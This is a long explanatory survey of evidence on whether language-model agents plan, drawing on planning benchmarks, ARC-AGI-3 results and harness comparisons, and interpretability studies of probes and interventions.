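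Something other than pattern matching could explain even the small loss. Gemini wrote much longer reasoning for the relabelled tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Random strings are also harder to keep track of, as they would be for a person.

A better objection is that some of these tasks can be solved by a routine. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This works for any number of blocks and doesn't require much foresight. GPT-5's longest valid plan, 1,729 steps, was for a domain about lifts, where the agent can fetch one passenger at a time. The models also did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In Sokoban, where one careless push can trap a box for good, Gemini solved only 15 of 45 tasks, though even the best planning program solved only 22.

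Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated or transposed each of their grids, or swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest path. No measure of the agent's performance changed significantly. Any heuristic behind its moves must therefore be more general than a preference for certain directions or layouts.

### Acting without looking

Corrêa's group set tasks that require a complete plan in advance. An agent can instead act, see what happens and think again, which ought to help. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, using 50 tasks in five domains. They described each task in ordinary language and checked every action against a hidden formal model. Two of the domains, managing servers and managing hospital beds, were new.

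In the offline condition, the model read the description and wrote out a whole plan. In the online condition, it worked as an agent and could look at the current state or change it, but an action that the rules didn't allow ended the run. The online agent had enough steps to read the description, write a whole plan and carry it out, so it should have done at least as well as the same model offline.

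GPT-4o had the best result in both settings, completing 31 of the 40 solvable tasks offline but only 16 online. Across all models, only 7.3% of actions came after a fresh check of the state. Runs averaged about six actions and 0.5 checks, even though the instructions advised the agent to check when unsure. About 84% of the failed online runs on solvable tasks ended with an action that the rules didn't allow.

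An agent that rarely checks the state might still be planning, because the tasks were fully predictable and a good planner could work out the state without checking. The offline models couldn't check it at all and did better than the agents. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents more likely committed to each action before they had a complete plan. Adding a second copy of the model to criticise each action didn't help.

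The results are from October 2026, but the models are much older. The experimenters chose GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each because these models don't produce long reasoning by default, and the prompting methods they were testing were designed for such models. The 40% is therefore not an estimate of what current agents can do. They also ran each configuration only once per task.

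### Tasks with no solution

Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible. In one, the destination city had no truck. A model that works out where the available actions lead might detect this. A model that bases its plans on a task's resemblance to other tasks should write a normal-looking plan, because an impossible delivery task looks much like a possible one.

The models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. More than half of the successes offline were on a single task in which the robot had no free gripper and could never pick anything up. The models wrongly claimed that a solvable task had no solution in only one of 1,440 attempts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 27% of impossible Blocksworld problems.

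*Hell or High Water* disabled every solution to some questions, with a clear error message each time. The models differed a lot in whether they identified these questions as unsolvable, and some kept trying until they ran out of turns.

Recognising that a task is impossible can be harder than solving a possible one, because it requires ruling out every plan rather than finding one that works. A planner with limited foresight could therefore fail to do it. The models may also fail because they learned in training that a question normally has an answer. Varying how many steps it takes to see that the task is impossible could separate these explanations. If a model misses even the cases where one step is enough, limited foresight isn't the explanation.

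### How much a score should count

Few agents pass or fail these tests completely, so we need a way to judge a mixed result. Suppose the warehouse's builders make 40 altered versions. In each, at least one gate jams open after use and there is no reset, so starting with the wrong gate spoils the later tests. The agent can find out about the jams beforehand, and it makes the right first move in 28 versions.

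Suppose also that planning, with some allowance for slips, predicts the right first move 80% of the time, while a crude heuristic ("start with gate 1") predicts it 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio tells us how much more probable the result is if the agent plans than if it uses the heuristic:

(0.8 / 0.3)^28 × (0.2 / 0.7)^12 ≈ 250,000

Each right move multiplies the odds of planning over the heuristic by about 2.7, and each wrong move multiplies them by about 0.29. Someone who initially thought the heuristic was 1,000 times more likely than planning should now think planning is 250 times more likely.

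Now suppose the rival is a richer heuristic, such as "start with the gate that has moved most smoothly so far", and that it predicts the right move 65% of the time. The ratio becomes

(0.8 / 0.65)^28 × (0.2 / 0.35)^12 ≈ 0.4

which is slightly against planning. The agent has done exactly the same thing in both cases. Its 28 right moves are overwhelming evidence against one heuristic and no evidence at all against the other, so the experimenter has to specify the rival before running the test. A sceptic who can choose it afterwards will always find a heuristic that predicts about 70%. People who believe the agent plans have the same freedom if they can lower their own 80% after seeing the score.

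The calculation also assumes that the 40 trials are independent. If the builders made ten versions, each in four copies that differ only in the colour of the panel, the agent might get all four copies of a version right or all four wrong. The results would then amount to 7 successes in 10 independent trials, and the ratio against the crude heuristic would fall from 250,000 to about 22.

Specifying the heuristic also lets the experimenter work out where it goes wrong. If it picks the right gate in 26 of the 40 versions, an agent that follows it should fail nearly all of the other 14, while a planner should get about 11 of them right. Building more versions like those 14 would distinguish the two much faster than adding versions without regard to whether the heuristic fails on them.

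This is hard to do with real models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 5.7% fewer tasks after relabelling, but we can't turn this drop into odds for or against planning, because nobody outside Google knows enough about its training data to say how many fewer a pattern matcher would have solved.

### Greedy choice

The way an agent fails may show what it was doing instead of planning. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning is usually a greedy method. At each step, the agent scores every available action by how good it looks now and takes the highest-scoring one.

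They prove that there is no limit to how much reward this can lose. If the agent scores action *a* above action *b*, they can construct an environment in which *a* leads to no reward and *b* leads to an enormous one. Keeping several promising sequences instead of one (beam search) doesn't solve the problem, because enough high-scoring dead ends can displace the right beginning. Simulating just one step ahead avoids the problem in some of these environments.

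The proofs are about the worst case and don't assume that the scores reflect later rewards, though some scores do. The model-free agent that visited the warehouse many times learned a value of 0.9 for opening gate 2, although the reward came only after the next action. A greedy agent with scores like these can do very well in a familiar environment. The proofs therefore show what would go wrong with poor scores, but we need an experiment to find out whether language models have poor scores.

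In the experiments, a model answered questions by following links through a database of facts, where some links were traps that looked relevant but led away from the answer. The greedy method and beam search often took a trap link at the first step, while a method that simulated later steps did so much less often. When the researchers forced the first move, all the methods did about equally well after a correct move and failed after a trap. This is good evidence that the first choice caused the failures, though most of it comes from a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B.

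Their remedy, FLARE, simulates possible futures to judge the next action, takes only that action, then repeats the process. With FLARE, the small model often beat GPT-4o reasoning in the usual way. But the search program around the model supplies much of the foresight, so this shows that the model and the program can plan together, not that the model can plan alone.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

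A much-discussed argument in 2025 was also about how many steps models can handle. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed once puzzles passed a certain complexity. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Alex Lawsen and others replied that the models had hit limits on answer length and that some of the other puzzles had no solution.

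Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tried to remove these problems. They used only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, and found that the length limit never cut off an answer. When they also let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time and see the result, the collapse came even earlier. The models got into loops, returning to earlier positions and often repeating the moves they had made from there, even though they could see their whole history.

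Loops like these look more like habit than planning, but the study covered two models and one puzzle, without repeated trials. A small chance of error on each move could also make accuracy collapse, since eight disks take at least 255 moves. Corrêa's group later obtained valid plans of several hundred steps, which shows that any such limit isn't the same for all models.

### Two planning abilities

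In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation: planning requires two abilities, and only one improves as models get larger. They gave open-weight models from three families 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some questions were about single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others were about the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions could lead to a given situation.

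They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. In the version that fitted best overall, the chance of a right answer is

σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the difficulties of the question for each ability, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Since the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If θ₁ − b₁ is 3 and θ₂ − b₂ is −2, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.12, or about 11%. Raising the first difference to 5 increases the chance only to about 12%.

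Huang and colleagues call the abilities operational reasoning, which concerns single steps, and structural enumeration, which concerns what is reachable over many steps. Among the Qwen models, operational reasoning rose steeply with the logarithm of model size, with a slope of 4.34, compared with 0.07 for structural enumeration. Written reasoning also improved only the first ability, and a harness with files for tracking the search didn't help with the second.

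In the warehouse, the agent would use operational reasoning to work out that pressing a control will open gate 1. It would use structural enumeration to work out that, once gate 1 has jammed, nothing it does can test gate 2. An agent that was good only at operational reasoning could make sensible moves for a long time and still get trapped. It would also struggle to recognise impossible tasks, as the models in the October 2026 test did.

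The format of a test's questions can hide this weakness. When the models reasoned in writing about which actions could ever become possible, they were right 63% of the time on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%, but less than 3% of the time when they had to produce the answer themselves. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on one type of question rose from 57% to 70% when the researchers gave it a complete and correct list of reachable situations. When it had to write a program to produce the list, its accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because it described the problem wrongly in the program.

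This may also explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve so many planning tasks. A model doesn't need to survey what is reachable when a routine like putting every block on the table works. But Gemini may instead be better at structural enumeration than the models Huang's group studied, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. The group tested no proprietary models and accepts that the ability might appear in larger models or with different training.

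## Learning the rules of games that come without instructions

Corrêa's and Huang's groups told their models the rules of every task. In an unfamiliar system, an agent has to learn the rules before it can plan with them. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, tests both abilities together and is probably the most direct public test of reasoning through an unknown environment.

### What the player sees

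The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves. The player knows which actions are available but not what they do, what the shapes stand for or what counts as winning. At launch, the prompt for models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covered only how to reply.

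*ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the games, explains how the designers tried to stop outside knowledge from helping players. They used no letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go", and they tried to avoid making the games similar to existing ones. Players can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and some pursue goals.

Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games, and 55 are fully private. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the other 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' commercial models. It currently bars the companies from keeping the data and turns off web search, but it accepts that some games may leak over time.

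### How the scoring works

About ten members of the public tried each game, and none of them had seen it before. To set the baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many moves they used and takes the median. If *h* is that number and *a* is the number of moves the model used, the model's score for the level is

min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

Suppose the human baseline is 20 moves. A model that takes 25 moves scores (20/25)², or 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. The test stops any model that reaches 100 moves, five times the baseline. A model that beats the baseline earns a small bonus. (The formula in the paper would allow a level score of up to 132%, but ARC Prize's documentation gives the maximum as 115%.)

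Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 has a weight of 5. A model that matches the human baseline on the first four levels and fails the last scores 10/15, or 67%. A model that finishes all five levels but always takes 50% more moves than the baseline scores 44%. The total score is the average over all games, so it isn't the share of games the model won.

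Only moves in the game count, and a model can think for any length of time between them, so planning ahead can raise its score.

The claim that people can solve every game means that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the public games that add up to 145 complete wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. Only 2 of 14 people finished the game bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A forum critic, momom2, objects that the baseline comes only from people who succeeded. This makes it stricter than a typical person's performance, so a model that beats it has outperformed a typical person. But ARC Prize paid people for each game they solved, not for saving moves, so they may have used more moves than they needed.

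### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under the scoring rules ARC Prize adopted in April. Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for that model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra.

These scores aren't strictly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward, and because of the cost, the foundation didn't retest the six earlier models. But the new prompt can't explain much of the rise, since Opus 4.8 was tested with it and scored only 1.5%.

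All these scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness. With a second harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this figure with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between the two models' Standard harness scores, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

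The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. At each turn, the Standard harness sends the model a record of the game so far. The model reasons privately, then replies with a move and any notes for later turns. The harness makes the move and adds the reply and the new grid to the record, but it discards the private reasoning. According to OpenAI's account from July, it also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most its last 40 or so grids. By comparison, the people studied in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 950 moves per completed game.

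The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, though ARC Prize can't read it. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter condenses it, which OpenAI calls compaction, instead of deleting the oldest part.

### Whether the second harness supplies the ability

OpenAI argues that the Standard harness hid what its models could do. It trains and sells its models with retained reasoning and compaction. When it turned on both, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without them, the model had to work out the game again at every move. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standardised setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. It also holds that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

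Suppose that after each press, an engineer inspecting the warehouse forgets everything except the last 40 positions of the lift and gates and what she wrote in her notebook. If she fails, she may be bad at working out how the lift behaves or at guessing which facts she will need later. Restoring her memory would remove the need to guess, but it wouldn't teach her anything new about lifts.

The Provider Adapter likewise contains no game rules and no program that searches for moves. It returns the model's own earlier output to the model. Some other harnesses supply much more, including one that researchers at Duke University built while working with three of the public games. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without this harness and 97.1% with it, but scored 0% on another game either way. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as evidence that success with a specially engineered harness doesn't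 carry over to new games. Astra did almost perfectly with the Provider Adapter across the 55 semi-private games, so the adapter doesn't have this problem.

ARC Prize also tested Astra at several settings for how much it reasons before each reply:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
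| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a lot in the Standard harness, where Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model that can't reason privately reasons in its reply, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, forgetting was a large part of the problem. But if the "none" setting does switch off private reasoning, retaining that reasoning can't explain the adapter's 96.7%, and the gain must come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so the odd figure for low effort could also be chance.

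The adapter seems mostly to reveal an ability that Astra has and Sol has to a lesser degree, though TNW credits the harness in its headline. With similar settings, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra completed every level. Still, a model that loses what it learned can't pursue a goal for long, so in practice the capability depends on both the model and its memory. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep its Standard test, because knowing what to write down is a useful skill in long tasks. But a low score can't show whether the model lacked that skill or couldn't learn the rules.

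Developers have since reported similar gains for Claude Opus 5. TNW reports that the model went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level when it used a harness from Nvidia. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, report the same result with a harness that saves each grid to a file and lets the model search the history and run its own code. That code could be doing some of the planning, so these results are weaker evidence about the model alone.

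### What went wrong in 160 replays

Scores this low or this high give little information about how a model plays. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at 160 replays of two models that scored below 1%. The staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in normal runs, so the staff used a special mode that prompted it to describe its thinking.

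The most common error was learning what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game called cd82, Opus 4.7 noticed by step 4 that one key rotated a container, and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint. It never used the two actions together to turn the container the right way and copy the target pattern. This looks like the gap Huang's group found between reasoning about single steps and reasoning about where many steps can lead.

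The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves testing that idea. A sceptic would predict this kind of mistake, where a superficial resemblance determines what the model tries.

In other cases, a model won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 moves even though it wrongly assumed that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, and the model kept relying on that assumption and never recovered. An agent could likewise get into a computer network without understanding why its method worked.

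Opus 4.7 tended to commit early to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often had the right idea among several others but didn't act on it. In ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect that the game depends on, but kept considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

### Astra's rules and programs

Astra's notes suggest that it had much less trouble turning observations into rules. For one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Other notes matched each control to its position on the grid, or recorded the turn, where the player was and which way it faced. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections.

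Astra's notes look like a world model, but they may not guide its moves. In Kambhampati's maze experiments, models did well even after training on intermediate steps that belonged to other mazes. A direct test would be to change one rule in Astra's notes and see whether its next moves follow the changed rule, but ARC Prize doesn't report one.

Programs are easier to check than notes, because anyone can run them and see whether their predictions are correct. In a separate harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find a way through, added the rules of combat, and then modelled the patrols. It also used a program to compare its predictions with what happened. If Astra chose its moves by running these programs, the agent was planning, although some of the planning took place in the code and not in the model.

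Astra also needed few moves. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it beat the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even when they won. Blind search can't explain this, since the designers had checked that luck alone wouldn't win the later levels. Long thinking between moves might explain it, but a model can't reliably save moves by thinking unless it predicts something about the game.

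### When players recognise a rule

Another way to study understanding is to compare when players recognise a rule with when they first see it work. Liu and colleagues had 64 people think aloud as they played the public games, and compared 144 of their completed games with 250 runs by models.

The researchers listed 354 rules, which they call mechanisms. For example, clicking on a green support removes it. A player triggers a rule at the first move where its condition holds and it changes the game, which code inside the game detects. A player recognises a rule at the first move where there is enough evidence that they understand it, either a correct statement or a deliberate action whose result rules out the other likely explanations. The researchers measured the number of moves from trigger to recognition. In tu93, one person identified the green square as the goal about nine moves before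 reaching it, so the figure for that rule is about −9.

Among rules for which the researchers could date both the trigger and the player's recognition, people recognized a rule an average of 90.8 moves after it was triggered, and models with harnesses did so after 24.4. A negative count means the player understood the rule before seeing it in action. This happened with 57 of the 1,425 such rules in people's games (4.0%) and with 5.6% to 13.2% of those in models' games, depending on the model and harness.

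Models may seem to understand rules sooner than people partly because they write more down, while people don't say everything they think. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge when recognition happened, and a manual check found 97 of 100 judgements correct. Visible evidence is also an unreliable guide to ability. Astra won all 25 public games with the Provider Adapter, but its visible record showed recognition of only 41.2% of the rules. It won only 12 games in the Standard harness, where the record showed recognition of 77.5%.

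Early recognition doesn't show whether a model reasoned from what it saw or remembered a similar game. One agent compared lf52 to peg solitaire, and another compared ft09 to Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing one light also switches its neighbours. The designers therefore didn't avoid every resemblance to existing games, which supports the sceptics. But people used outside analogies in 25.7% of their games, slightly more often than the models did (21.8% of successful runs). Liu and colleagues warn that recognising a rule early doesn't prove that a model met it in training, and they suggest using games whose rules contradict familiar expectations. A player that relies on resemblance should be confidently wrong at first in such games, and it would be useful to count how many moves it takes to notice.

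There is already some evidence that models notice their mistakes. In 119 successful runs with harnesses, the researchers found 593 wrong beliefs about the rules, and the models later corrected 451 of them, or 76%. People corrected 11 of 15. The models' rate is probably lower in general, because these runs were all successful, but the argument from correction depends on this kind of revision.

Models can also lose a correct belief. Astra abandoned or changed 55 of the 221 rules it had recognised in the Standard harness, compared with 4 of 132 with the Provider Adapter. This difference fits OpenAI's explanation that the Standard harness made the model forget, though changes of mind are harder to detect when the reasoning is hidden.

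### What each side still has to explain

Astra's success on the semi-private games can't have come from stored sequences unless the games leaked, and the number of moves rules out blind search. Astra may have used short templates, but anyone who argues this has to explain how it chose the right ones in games that nobody had explained to it.

Astra may have trained on many similar games, which a company could generate and check automatically. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something similar happened with ARC Prize's older visual puzzles, intentionally or not. Gemini 3 Deep Think once wrote the correct colour for each number in a puzzle, although the prompt hadn't named the test or said which number meant which colour. ARC Prize reports no such evidence for Astra, but outsiders can't rule out that it trained on similar games. If such training explains Astra's success, its score should fall much more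 than people's on new games built on different principles.

ARC Prize checks for this kind of training partly by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. The comparison is currently hard to interpret because the foundation's documents give conflicting accounts of which games are harder. Its April paper says the private games are harder, while its current testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

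People who think models can plan have to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of Corrêa's ordinary planning tasks than a dedicated planning program did, while a preview version of the same model scored only 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3. Either planning with known rules is a separate ability from discovering them, or the Standard harness kept the model from showing most of what it could do. Running that model with its memory intact would help show which explanation is right.

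Even a perfect score leaves a lot untested. The rules of these games never change, and most of what matters is visible on the grid. Every level has a solution, and a player can restart after a mistake. An agent in a computer network sees very little of the network at first, may lock itself out with one wrong command, and may have an impossible goal. Astra's results therefore don't show how it would handle a gate that jams permanently, or whether it would notice that a task couldn't be done.

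ARC Prize accepts that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden conditions, chance and delayed effects. Delayed effects would be especially useful for studying planning, because an agent would have to connect a result with an action it took many moves earlier, when several actions since then could also have caused it.

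## Whether planning can be found inside the model

An agent's moves don't show what it worked out beforehand. Planning depends on a world model, so researchers have looked for one inside language models, and for signs that it guides the models' behavior.

A language model converts each token in its context into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates that list in dozens of successive layers before it predicts the next token. Researchers can use a probe to read information from the activations, or intervene by changing them to see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

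### Reading activations and changing them

To build a probe for the warehouse, a researcher would record an agent's activations at thousands of moments, some with gate 2 open and some with it shut, then train a small program to tell from the activations whether the gate was open. If the program also works on new recordings, the activations contain information about gate 2.

Finding this information in the activations doesn't show that the agent uses it. The harness tells the model where the gates are, so the activations will probably reflect their positions whether or not they affect the next press. A powerful probe may also compute something that the model didn't. Predicting a model's later output from its activations isn't enough to show planning either. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could probably predict many future tokens of a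 model that is only counting 0, 2, 4, 6, even though this takes no planning.

To intervene, the researcher would copy activations from a moment when gate 2 was open into a moment when it was shut, then let the agent continue. If the agent now calls the lift without opening the gate, the copied information affected its choice. The researcher should also copy unrelated activations, because any large change might disrupt the agent.

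Only an intervention can show that the model uses the information. A failed intervention doesn't rule this out, since the model may hold the same fact somewhere else. A successful intervention on the model's information about gate 2 would not be evidence of planning, because a model that calls the lift out of habit whenever a gate is open would respond the same way. To test for planning, the researcher has to find a representation of a later event, change it, and see whether the steps leading up to that event also change.

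### Rhymes chosen in advance

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because a model can choose its rhyme before it starts the second line or only when it gets to the end. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked at features, which are patterns of activation that tend to go with one idea. They found features for "rabbit" active before the second line began. These features also promoted the words "like a", which prepare for the ending "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

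They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word. A poem about moonlight, for example, ended with "the path of a lone white rabbit". That line doesn't rhyme with the first, but its earlier words do lead up to "rabbit".

This is good evidence that Haiku can choose a word and then write towards it. But when the model writes a poem, no environment reacts to its words. Anthropic also describes the tasks in the study as simple and says its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

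Other models may complete couplets differently. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from three families whose weights are public. In the largest model of each family, a probe could often predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Ma and Rui then swapped activations between pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". When they replaced the activations at the last word of the "fright" line with those from the "fear" line, one model rhymed with "fear" instead, writing "and hoped that someone would appear".

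The table shows how often the model adopted the other line's rhyme when they swapped the activations in every layer, either at the last word or at the line break:

| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. The other models went back to the rhyming word when producing a rhyme, even though a probe could find the rhyme at the line break in the largest of them. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one position to another.

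There were only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough. Ma and Rui also counted a change of rhyme as a success, without testing whether the words before the rhyme changed to prepare for it. Their prompts already supplied the first few words of the second line. Gemma-3-27B may therefore have moved the rhyme to a more convenient place without planning the line around it.

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard. They require the model to have a representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word, which they call forward planning, and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit, which they call backward planning. Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", the model must already represent "accountant" in some form.

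Researchers tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was right. Suppressing features for words like "accountant" made a correct "an" less likely, while strengthening them fivefold helped models that had chosen the wrong article. The features had much less effect when the researchers froze the rest of the network, so much of their influence on "an" came through other parts of the network.

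That is planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but only one word ahead. The same models showed much less planning on couplets. When the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the words of their original line did. The models were aiming for a rhyme sound without choosing earlier words to fit it, except in a few cases where, for example, a feature for "night" led to the whole phrase "in the night".

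### Two criteria applied to code

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test that would work on any text. Their two criteria concern a feature that is active just before the model writes one token, and a target token that the model will write later.

Each feature adds a particular list of numbers to the activations, and the model has a fixed way of converting activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. To test for future-token encoding, the researchers apply that conversion to the feature alone. The feature encodes the target if the target is among the tokens with the highest scores.

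Precursor influence means that the feature affects the tokens leading up to the target. To test for it, the researchers multiply the feature's numbers by a chosen strength, subtract the result from the activations at an earlier position, and let the model write again. The feature passes only if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the target changes, and the target disappears from the output.

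A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. If a feature encodes the target but affects it only just before the model writes it, Nainani and colleagues say the model is improvising.

They applied this to 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. The other 36 had no clear classification. In some of these the target was already in the prompt, and in others the suppression produced nonsense.

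In one task, the model had to write a program that arranges a list of digits into the largest possible number. Its solution began by sorting the digits, and a feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote the name of the list. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model started the program differently, never sorted anything and failed the tests.

Another case is less convincing. The model had to write a program to calculate tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), which are given by n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The researchers found a feature pointing towards the "2" in this formula, and when they suppressed it, the model wrote an incorrect program. But the feature was active at the word "find" in the instructions, before the model had read what it had to find. Activations at a word can depend only on that word and earlier ones, so they can't have contained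 a plan for this formula. The feature may have contributed something general, and suppressing it may have caused the error. The criteria can therefore count a feature as planning when it isn't.

Still, the labels seem to reflect a meaningful difference between the tasks. A version of the model that wasn't trained to follow instructions solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral numbers task, it had features for two competing targets, and suppressing the wrong one led it to the right formula. The planned tasks may just be harder, but the tetrahedral result suggests that a model can also fail by working toward the wrong target.

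### What a model represents in a grid

Navigation is closer to what an agent does in an unfamiliar system. Arghal and colleagues, whose agent detoured for a useless key, also trained probes on its activations as it crossed ordinary grids.

One probe used the activations and the coordinates of a square to predict whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. It was right about 70% of the time. It usually labelled the goal's square correctly but gave several neighbouring squares the same label. Between 42% and 74% of the agent's wrong moves, depending on the size of the grid, would have been right on a map made from the probe's predictions. The agent may therefore have been acting sensibly on an inaccurate map of the grid. Some of these moves must have fit the map by luck, though, since there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good.

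Another probe tried to read the agent's next ten moves all at once. The researchers avoided a probe that predicts one move at a time because it could have used each predicted move to guess the next, and so built a plan that wasn't in the activations. These are the shares of runs in which the probe got every move right up to a given point:

| Moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
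|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 54% | 25% |
| First four | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| First five | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Written reasoning made the next move easier to read but later moves harder to read. The map's accuracy also fell from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a broad picture of the grid and a rough route, then narrows its focus to the move it has to make.

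Comparing the probe with random guessing makes its predictions of later moves look more impressive than they are. The figures for random guessing assume that each move is independent, but routes have straight stretches, so anyone who guessed the first move correctly and repeated it would often get several right. A probe that could read only the positions of the agent and the goal would also beat random guessing, by predicting moves toward the goal, so it would be a better comparison. The researchers also didn't intervene on the model, so they can't say whether the agent used the map or the route.

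Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, followed up with the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a grid with a key and a locked door. They ask whether the agent's move is the best one given what it seems to believe. A probe supplies the belief, as a probability q(s) for each possible state s of the grid. A second model, fitted to the agent's own choices, supplies a value g for each state. If T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, the belief-action gap is

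max over a of Σ q(s) × g(T(s, a)) − Σ q(s) × g(T(s, chosen action))

The gap is zero if the agent chose the action with the highest expected value. If the best action is moving right, which is worth 0.8 on average given the agent's beliefs, and the agent instead moves up, which is worth 0.3, the gap is 0.5.

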